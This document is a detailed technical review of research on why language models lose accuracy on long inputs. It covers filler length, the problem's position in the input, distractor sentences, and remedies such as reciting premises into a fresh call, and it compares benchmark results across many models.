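| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Hidden tokens | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space lowered scores by far the most here, although Du and colleagues had chosen it as the least distracting filler. Visible neutral text lowered them by only 1.6 points and seems the better control for length. Liu did not test neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, or on mathematics. It is therefore unknown how much of the 15 to 20 points lost on GSM8K comes from length and how much from the unusual gap.

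### Are long distances too rare in training?

Du and colleagues link the loss to how rarely models are trained on pairs of tokens that are far apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had proposed the same cause for failures to find facts. A text of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs that are *i* tokens apart, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the greatest distance. Only about 6% of all pairs are more than three quarters of the text apart. Many training texts are shorter than the window, which lowers the share further, to below 5% in one large training collection.

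To see whether this matters, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2K tokens and the other on up to 4K. They regularly measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The 4K model reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. When each model first reached 1,280 tokens, it had trained on that distance about 100 billion times, which suggests that the length a model can handle depends on how often it has trained on that distance.

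They then changed the position numbers in existing models so that distant tokens appeared to be at shorter, more common distances. This raised seven models' scores on the four-number test by an average of 18 points without further training. But both experiments tested how well models find facts, so they don't show that rare distances make models calculate worse.

Llama 3.1 8B is also hard to explain this way. An and colleagues found that its ability to find hidden numbers dropped sharply only at distances above 90,000 tokens, yet its GSM8K accuracy fell with a gap of 30,000 tokens. For the explanation to hold, calculation would have to be much more sensitive to unfamiliar distances than search is.

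Du and colleagues did not run either of two experiments that could test the proposed cause. The first would apply the same change of position numbers to long GSM8K inputs with visible neutral filler. Because the text would stay the same, a recovery in accuracy would suggest that the long distances had lowered it. The second, which would take more compute, would train two models that differ only in how often they see long distances and compare their losses on the same problems.

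A later paper by two of the same researchers attributes more of the problem to RoPE itself. According to Wu and colleagues, the fast components help a model distinguish neighbouring positions but make attention scores fluctuate over long distances. Distance alone can then reverse which of two tokens gets the higher score. In their example, a model processing the word "country" gives "France" more weight than "chair" at a short distance, but less at a longer one. Across 49 test settings, reasoning tasks were more prone to such reversals, while searches among several similar entries suffered more from poor separation of neighbouring positions.

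They also rescaled or froze the fast components without retraining the models. Accuracy improved in nearly two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of several adjustments for each task using the same examples they used to calculate the gain.

If rare distances cause the drop in performance, enough training on long texts should remove it. If RoPE causes it, training should help less, and some of the drop should return at long enough distances.

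### Larger and newer models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between the premises and the question. The table shows each model's GSM8K accuracy without the blank space and the change in percentage points at each length.

| Model | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
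| Gemini 2.0 | 83.2% | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |

GPT-4o's performance had dropped as much by 7,500 tokens as by 30,000, and Gemini did better with blank space than without. Neither result fits a simple rule that each extra token lowers performance a little more. Both models got all the sums right at every length, including lengths where Mistral and Llama mostly failed.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than those for the open models, because the commercial models may not have found every premise. The researchers did not measure recitation, since these models sometimes refused to recite the text. The paper also calls the Claude model 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and Claude's results for the sums are identical to its results for programming, which suggests a copying error. Claude's MMLU score fell to 14.6% at 30,000 tokens, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so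 it had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

The team ran each experiment once, and Mistral's GSM8K accuracy without filler ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across the main experiments. Small differences between experiments may therefore mean little. The large losses are harder to dismiss, but they come from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Tests of newer models give mixed results. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of real-world data, found no statistically significant change between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Since the test couldn't distinguish Gemini's 11-point fall from chance, it could easily miss a loss like GPT-4o's. It would also miss any loss that occurs before 200,000 tokens. In *Reasoning Shift*, recent models lost accuracy on olympiad problems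 that followed a long irrelevant text, but they also wrote shorter reasoning traces.

### Solving in a fresh, short input

If a model can recite a problem from a long input but not solve it there, it can do the two steps separately. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text, then gave it only that text and the question in a new call. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as filler.

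| Filler (tokens) | Solved directly | Recited, then solved in a new call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At 26,250 tokens, accuracy rose by 31 points. Unlike the separate recitation test, this experiment links retrieval and solution on each problem, because the second call receives only what the first call copied. Mistral must therefore have retrieved enough to solve about two thirds of the problems, nearly twice as many as it solved directly.

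The remedy helped GPT-4o less on question answering in RULER. The largest gain was 4 points, on questions that may need facts from several documents. At 128K tokens, the remedy did not change the scores on the simpler questions.

The method fails when the first call leaves out a premise, because the second call can't recover it. For this reason, the open models did worse on RULER with the method than without it. GSM-∞ would also be a hard case, because a model must do some of the reasoning before it knows which quantities to copy.

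A more flexible method lets the model return to the text as often as needed. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) use a program called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long text outside the model's input. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and can send any part to a new model call with its own question. They tested it on all 794 LongReason questions at the 128K setting.

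| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the input | 69.1% | 63.1% |
| Text outside the input, code only | 79.6% | 44.7% |
| Text outside the input, code and new calls | 85.3% | 44.6% |

For Qwen3.8-27B, about two thirds of the 16-point gain came from keeping the text outside the input and searching it with code, and the new calls added the rest. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 18 points with either version, so it probably struggled to search the text with code. Reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raised its score with the full program to 74.9%, higher than its score with the whole text in its input.

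Training on example solutions raised Qwen3.8-27B's score to 90.1%. The examples came from artificial tasks designed to resemble the benchmarks, including LongReason, so practice with this kind of question may explain part of the improvement. The main results also don't include a score for the same questions without filler, so it isn't clear how much of the long input's effect the program removed. The program also needs a lot of computation. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 18 turns and 87 new calls per question across eight benchmarks.

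### Shortening an input without losing premises

A shorter input helps only if it still contains the premises. Researchers who study length by cutting a passage from the middle of a long input may delete facts that the model needs, and the lower score will then look like evidence that models do better with longer inputs.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured how serious this mistake can be. The two main tests were BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people, places and objects through the text of old books, and GraphWalks, which gives the model a long list of links and has it find the points that can be reached in a certain number of steps. Arjmandi reduced each input to 75%, 50% and 25% of its length in two ways, by cutting out the middle and by removing only text that the answer did not depend on.

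When the middle of each input was cut so that 25% of the input remained, all the facts survived in only 0.8% of the BABILong inputs. In GraphWalks, the correct answer could still be worked out from 26% of the inputs. The table shows how the cut affected accuracy on BABILong.

| Model | Full input | 25% left, middle cut | 25% left, facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
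| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

When the needed facts stayed in, shortening the input helped Haiku and Sonnet and made no significant difference to the other two models. Cutting the middle, which can remove those facts, made shorter inputs look much worse, especially for the strongest models, which had the most correct answers to lose. On GraphWalks, cutting the middle also hurt all four models, while cutting that kept the needed facts caused no significant change.

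The two methods did not always produce inputs of the same length. A quarter of the BABILong inputs had no filler, so careful cutting left them unchanged, while cutting the middle still removed facts. The careful method also requires the researcher to know which text matters. Arjmandi could identify it automatically because both tests have a regular structure, but collections of company reports lack one. For questions like SciTrek's, which may require counting or adding up details from every article, there may be little that a researcher can safely remove.

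A ceiling effect, which Arjmandi suggests is why Opus did not improve, can't explain its results on the harder BABILong questions. On questions that require two facts, Opus scored 90% with no filler and 40% with 32K tokens. When the longer inputs were cut to about 8K, with every fact kept, it scored 35%. There were only 20 questions at each length, but the pattern matches GSM-∞, where models lost most of their score by 8K. An input cut to a quarter of its length can still be long enough to cause nearly all of the loss, so it can't replace a short-input baseline.

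## Where in the input the problem stands

Accuracy on a long input can also depend on where the problem is in it. The best-known evidence is about finding answers, not calculating them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models of that time 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by a question someone had typed into Google. Only one passage contained the answer, and a search program had chosen the others because they closely matched the question. The researchers moved the answer passage through the list and measured accuracy at each position on 2,655 questions.

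Most models did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last and worst when it was in between, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%. Llama 2 7B was an exception to the U shape, as its accuracy was higher only when the right passage was at the end of the input.

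In a second test, the models had to find one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at its worst position in the longest list. It scored 100% when the researchers put the requested code both before and after the list. These models process text from left to right, so a request that comes only at the end can't affect how they process the list. However, putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference.

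### Newer models and longer inputs

The effect is much smaller in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 passages and 500 English questions. The gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a faint U shape, which flattened further when the DeepSeek models wrote a long reasoning trace first. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test, because the other passages were chosen at random rather than as the closest matches to the question. Gaps of two or three points could also be due to chance.

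The shape of the curve depends on how full the context window is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8K to 128K tokens. They found the U shape mainly when the input took up no more than half the window. With longer inputs, facts near the start lost their advantage, and accuracy rose the closer the facts were to the end.

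Part of the pattern may come from the models' design. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a position bias for an untrained model with random weights. It also cites a proof that two standard design features favour opposite ends of the input. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which favours the start, and each layer passes a token's own content directly to the next layer, which favours the end.

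Training can reduce the weakness in the middle of the input. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the base model Hunyuan-A13B was worst at predicting an answer when the needle was 30% to 80% of the way into inputs of 16K to 64K tokens. Further training on long texts made those predictions much better.

### Why calculation could be different

In the Wikipedia test, the model can copy its answer from the passage. To solve the Natalia problem, a model has to find the facts and then calculate with them. Position could matter less for this task, because a model that copies "48 clips in April" into its reasoning trace puts the premise at the end of the text. But it could also matter more, because the model may have to return to the middle of the input several times during a long calculation, and Whitecross and Rahimi found that models copy less reliably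 after reasoning.

In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) included competition mathematics problems in a test of position, but the text they hid was the final answer, sometimes with the worked solution. Across the test's three subjects, models did worse when short hidden texts came later in the input, whereas Veseli and colleagues found a preference for the end. The models only had to find the answer, so the result doesn't show how position affects calculation.

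Veseli and colleagues asked two true-or-false questions about each problem. The first tested retrieval and could be answered from a single premise, while the second required combining several. When a model got the first question right, it got the second right 72% to 82% of the time, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the first wrong. When the first answer was right, accuracy on the second question also varied much less with the problem's position in the input, and for some models hardly at all. The researchers conclude that the position bias in reasoning comes largely from retrieval. Some of the correct first answers were lucky guesses, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and this may explain part of the remaining bias. The problems needed short logical steps and no arithmetic.

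### Context Rot Evaluation

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested position with arithmetic problems. Their Context Rot Evaluation puts a GSM8K problem either in the middle of the input or at the very end, just before the model's reply. The whole problem moves, including its question, whereas in the Wikipedia test the question stayed at the end. The researchers used 50 problems per condition, inputs of 8K, 32K and 64K tokens, and three kinds of filler:

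- other GSM8K problems with worked solutions
- other GSM8K problems without solutions
- Wikipedia and news prose

The researchers tested five models first and four newer ones later. When the problem was at the end of the input, the models solved 82% to 100% of the problems with either kind of GSM8K filler. The table shows the change in percentage points when the problem moved from the end to the middle. An asterisk marks statistically significant drops, which the researchers reported only for solved filler.

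| Model | Solved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K | Unsolved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86* | −84* | −94* | −54 | −90 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88* | −76 | −20 | −94 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34* | −26 | −30 | −48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −54 | −42 | −36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −8 | −16 | −32* | −56 | −44 | −54 |
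| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |

When the filler was solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% with the target problem at the end of a 64K input to 8% with it in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, and the other three newer models barely changed. When the filler was unsolved problems, all four newer models lost accuracy at every length, by 16 to 56 points.

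Neutral prose lowered scores far less. At 8K, none of the first five models' scores changed by more than 4 points. At 64K, MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 still scored within 2 points of their results with the problem at the end. Qwen was the exception, losing about 30 points at both 32K and 64K over two samples of problems. The published results don't include neutral prose for the four newer models.

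Each score comes from only 50 problems, so a 12-point drop is six problems, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Some sizeable drops will also occur by chance across 27 comparisons, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.00037 for each. Only six drops with solved filler passed, three of them Qwen's. By the same test, nine of the newer models' twelve drops with unsolved filler would pass. The exceptions are DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 32K and 64K, and Kimi-K2.6 at 8K.

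A second sample of problems gave similar results for Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash at 64K. But DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 90% of the new problems placed in the middle of unsolved filler, compared with 76% of those in the first sample, so its 22-point loss is uncertain.

Longer inputs did not always make the drop worse. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22% of unsolved problems placed in the middle of the input at 8K, 76% at 32K and 4% at 64K. When the researchers doubled the limit on its reply length, it scored 19% at 8K and 74% at 32K, so the jump between those lengths is probably not luck. The researchers never put the problem at the start, so their results can't show whether accuracy follows a U shape or simply falls with distance from the end.

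### What the second copy and the wrong answers show

Zhang and colleagues used two diagnostics to look for the cause. The first was to add a second copy of the problem at the end of the input. At 8K, this brought accuracy to within 4 points of the normal end score for all nine models. At 64K with solved filler, it did the same for MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5, but Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short.

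The researchers also tried putting both copies in the middle. The table compares the two kinds of repetition for five models at 8K, with solved filler for Qwen and unsolved filler for the others.

| Model | One copy, end | One copy, middle | Two copies, middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
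| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

Kimi k2.5 recovered almost completely even though neither copy of the problem was near the end. If the model could not read or reason about text in the middle, a second copy there should have helped little. Repetition makes one problem stand out from the rest, so the model may have had trouble telling which problem to solve. But a second copy also gives a model another chance to read the problem. The second copy also barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

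The second diagnostic compared wrong answers with the answers to the filler problems. For the first five models, 76% of wrong answers matched a filler answer when the problem was in the middle of the input, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, which are more likely in longer inputs because they contain more filler answers. The 22% figure is also based on few errors, because the models rarely failed when the problem was at the end.

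Qwen's detailed results are harder to explain by coincidence. With solved filler at 8K, every wrong answer it gave to a problem in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem, the one just before its reply. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a different kind of error, since no more than 18% of its wrong answers to problems in the middle at 8K matched any filler answer.

### Did the models answer the wrong question?

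Someone given a sheet of a hundred school problems, with Natalia's somewhere in the middle and no sign of which one to solve, might reasonably answer the last one, but this test would mark that wrong. When the target comes at the end, its position shows which problem to answer. The written description of Context Rot Evaluation states only that the researchers embedded the target among the filler, not how the prompt identified it.

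The results for the three fillers fit this explanation well. In neutral prose, the target is the only question, and most models lost almost no accuracy. When the filler is solved problems, the target is the only problem without a solution, so a careful reader can still identify it, and three of the four newer models did. When the filler is unsolved problems, that clue is missing, and all nine models lost accuracy.

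Filler also lowered scores when the target stayed at the end of the input. In a smaller experiment with multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, Zhang and colleagues put the target at the end of 8K inputs filled with unsolved questions. Adding this filler lowered MiMo-v2-Flash's score from 100% to 54%, Qwen's from 90% to 46% and GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 96% to 68%. They attribute the drops to the similar format of the target and the filler. On GSM8K, unsolved filler lowered the first five models' scores by no more than 6 points when the target was at the end.

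But some instruction or difference in format must have identified the target problem, and some models used it better than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 82% of the problems in the middle of 64K inputs of unsolved questions. An input of that length holds hundreds of school problems, so the model could not have picked the right one so often by luck.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence of weak reasoning, since the models solved the same kind of problems at the end of equally long inputs. Most models probably failed mainly at picking out the target problem. This is a retrieval failure if the prompt identified the target clearly; otherwise, it is a flaw in the test. The researchers acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain their results. They could test whether the target was unclear by numbering every problem and ending each input with an instruction such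 as "Solve problem 57". If accuracy in the middle then matched accuracy at the end, the unclear target would have caused the original drop.

Competition from other problems can't explain Qwen 2.5-7B's loss in neutral prose, because the target was the only problem in the input. The loss is the experiment's best evidence that position alone can hurt performance, although it doesn't show whether Qwen failed to find the problem or to solve it. Qwen 2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for larger or newer models.

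LongReason gives a rough idea of how much the question's position matters when the input contains only one question. Ling and colleagues put the question either before or after all the passages. GPT-4o scored 75.4% with the question first and 77.3% with it last at 8K tokens, and 66.0% and 73.4% at 128K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4 points higher with the question last at 8K, but the order made no difference at 128K. These models are also from 2024, and the losses from putting the question first are far smaller than most of the losses among unsolved problems.

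### What benchmarks and developers report

A benchmark that reports only an average can hide a position effect. MiMo-v2-Flash scores 96% when the problem is at the end of a 64K input and 8% when it is in the middle. If a test split its problems evenly between those positions, the average would be 52%, which looks like mediocre ability everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues audited 11 long-input benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. The needle test and RULER control position but mainly test retrieval. BABILong and LongReason partly control position, and InfiniteBench controls it only in some tasks. The other six (LongBench, SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS, L-Eval, LooGLE and 100-LongBench) leave the needed information wherever it occurs in the documents.

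The gap is narrower than the audit suggests, because the audit covers only those 11 benchmarks. Levy and colleagues had already varied all three factors in 2024 for questions that combine two facts, though only up to 3,000 tokens. MATHHAY, which the audit also leaves out, uses document positions chosen after placement trials.

The researchers also checked what developers had published about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 by 10 May 2026. They looked for results on seven long-input benchmarks for each model and found none of the 28 in the main results tables. Those tables did contain 20 of 28 possible results for coding and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

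Four long-input results appeared in secondary tables. DeepSeek reported LongBench-V2 for its base model, and GLM's developer reported the needle test, RULER and HELMET for a 9-billion-parameter model it used to compare designs. Even a score in a main table would not always have shown the effect of position, since LongBench doesn't control position.

The audit covers four Chinese developers and stops in May, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publish such results, or whether any developer has started to since then. The scores by position for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 described above come from outside researchers, and they measure how well the models find an answer in 20 passages, not how well they calculate.

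## What the surrounding text contains

Filler of the same length can lower scores by very different amounts depending on what it contains. In Zhang and colleagues' test, moving a problem to the middle of 8K tokens of ordinary prose barely affected the first five models, but moving it to the middle of 8K tokens of unsolved school problems lowered all five models' scores.

The table lists filler by how easily a solver could mistake it for a premise, from least to most easily. Each row adds its filler to the problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.

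| Filler | Addition to the problem | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space | a run of spaces | It contains no facts. |
| Unrelated prose | "The ferry leaves the island at dawn." | It shares no names, objects or numbers with the problem. |
| Same-topic text | "Natalia keeps her clips in a blue tin." | It looks relevant but gives no number. |
| Competing number | "In April of the previous year, Natalia sold clips to 60 friends." | A solver who uses 60 answers 90 instead of 72. |

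A careful reader can rule out the competing number by its date. Without the words "of the previous year", the text would contradict itself, and 90 would be as good an answer as 72. Some well-known results come from questions that may contain this kind of contradiction.

The ranking is by resemblance, which does not always match how much the text hurts performance. Blank space, for example, lowered one small model's exam score far more than ordinary text did.

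### One irrelevant sentence in a short problem

Researchers first studied distractors in short problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote out its steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions.

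In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model used the neighbour's 10 and answered $960. With another, it answered $96 without using the 10, so an irrelevant sentence can cause an error even when the model doesn't calculate with its number.

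The researchers built the sentences from templates to compare different kinds. The model solved 63.1% of the problems when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. Names related to the problem's characters, such as "Maria's neighbor", lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%. Numbers close in size to those in the problem lowered it less, from 74.6% to 70.2%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

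*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) compared kinds of distractor in Bangla word problems, using models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Numbers about someone else's items of the same type were the most harmful, with error rates of 46% to 94% depending on the model. Error rates were 24% to 81% with extra properties of the problem's own items, and 27% to 86% with events that had no effect, such as a cancelled plan. These rates include errors that the models would have made without a distractor. Qwen3-8B writes a long reasoning trace, but its accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on one of the two problem sets when distractors were added.

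### The NoOp clauses and the 2026 re-test

A better-known test, from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), adds clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer, called NoOp ("no operation") clauses. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

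Accuracy fell by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview compared with ordinary GSM8K problems. Llama 3 8B's score rose only from 18.6% to 19.6% when it was shown eight solved versions of the same question without the added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such results as evidence that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. However, the same kind of examples raised Mistral 7B's score from 16.2% to 62.5%.

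Researchers who repeated the test in March 2026 disputed this conclusion. The original NoOp questions were not public, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses and GPT-5.5 check whether each one was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 were judged irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a reasonable solver would take into account.

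The researchers reproduced the original drop almost exactly when they included all the clauses. With only the 117 approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. Many of the supposed reasoning errors may therefore have been sensible responses to unclear questions.

The re-test doesn't show how many of the original questions were unclear. The kiwi clause is hardly ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. GPT-5.5 may also have rejected the clauses most likely to confuse any language model, leaving an easier test. The other auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The two often disagreed, but the drop disappeared with either selection.

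In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked inside Llama 3.3 70B for the source of the errors. They paired each NoOp clause with a neutral clause of the same length and with the same numbers. Then they selected 346 pairs of problems where the model was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the NoOp clause.

Llama 3.3 70B processes text in 80 successive layers. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the NoOp problem with that of the neutral version, one layer at a time. Replacing it at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 the replacement had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that the model selects its operations between those layers and fills in the numbers around layer 40.

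The clause therefore seems to make the model plan the wrong calculation, such as an extra subtraction. This is a reasoning failure, because the model can have every premise and still use an unneeded fact. Strengthening 134 of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads.

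### GSM-DC: more distractors and more steps

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that, like GSM-∞, builds each problem from a graph of quantities. A program fixes the path of calculations that leads to the answer, then attaches exactly as many distractors as the researchers choose.

In one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, or 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets, or 16. To keep large numbers from causing errors, GSM-DC takes only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1. The distractors give the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus and the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus.

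A program scores the model's written solution in three ways:

- Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every necessary quantity and no others.
- Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct.
- Answer accuracy considers only the final number.

The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps, with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Even with 15 distractors, the problems are a few hundred words long, so length is unlikely to explain such large drops.

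Path and step accuracy understate how well the models do for someone who only wants the answer, because a solution that calculates one unnecessary quantity and then ignores it fails on both. Answer accuracy also fell as distractors were added but stayed relatively high. There were only five possible answers, though, so a model on the wrong path would still be right about one time in five by chance.

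Yang and colleagues describe the growth in errors with a power law:

error rate ∝ *m*<sup>δ</sup>

where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five, which means that each added distractor did more harm in longer problems. The formula is only a loose description, however. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and 15, but Grok's step errors at five steps rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

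The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, with different numbers of distractors. The table shows its step accuracy.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% |
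| Mixed | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled the score on problems that contained them, without lowering the score on clean problems. But training with few distractors lowered the score on clean problems by 15 points, for no obvious reason. The gains on problems longer than those in training were small. Llama 3.2 1B is also very small, so larger models may respond differently.

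On problems of up to 15 steps with distractors, the model trained without distractors chose the wrong path 59% of the time and made an arithmetic error on the right path another 5% of the time. Mixed training reduced these figures to 25% and less than 2%. The main difficulty was therefore choosing which quantities to use, although mixed training also made the arithmetic more reliable.

### The first hard distractors in a long input

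Adding distractors to a short problem also makes it longer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the total length fixed and changed only the mix of easy filler and hard distractors. Each input contained a passage with the answer to a factual question, surrounded by this other text. The easy filler repeated a few sentences such as "The grass is green." The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search program found for the question, after GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer.

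The table shows accuracy at 128K tokens as hard distractors replaced the easy filler. The last column shows a separate condition in which all the filler was random Wikipedia passages. Natural Questions items require single facts, while HotpotQA items require connecting facts from different passages. Each score comes from 200 questions.

| Model and question set | Easy only | 1% hard | 10% hard | Hard only | Random Wikipedia only |
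|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.0% | 60.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 68.5% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

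Replacing the first 10% of the filler caused at least half of the total drop in every row. That 10% is around a hundred passages, so the result does not show that two or three distractors are enough to cause a large drop. On HotpotQA, random passages hurt Llama and Qwen3-Next about as much as hard ones did. Repeated sentences may be unusually easy to ignore, which would exaggerate the effect of replacing them with anything else.

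Gao and colleagues explain the early drop by how models divide their attention. Suppose the filler consists of *N* passages, each as long as the one with the answer, and a share *p* of them are hard distractors. Leaving aside the question and instructions, the attention on the right passage is about

1 / (1 + *N*(1 − *p*)e<sup>−*E*</sup> + *N p* e<sup>−*H*</sup>)

*E* is how far an easy passage's attention score falls below the right passage's, and *H* is the same difference for a hard passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, *E* measured about 7 to 10 and *H* about 2 to 3. Because the formula uses exponentials, a hard passage receives several hundred times as much attention as an easy one.

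With 1,000 passages, *E* = 8.5 and *H* = 2.5, the right passage gets 83% of the attention when all the filler is easy. Its share falls to 49% when 1% of the filler is hard, 11% when 10% is hard, and 1% when all of it is hard. The first hundred hard passages already draw most of the attention away from the right passage, so adding more can reduce its share only a little further.

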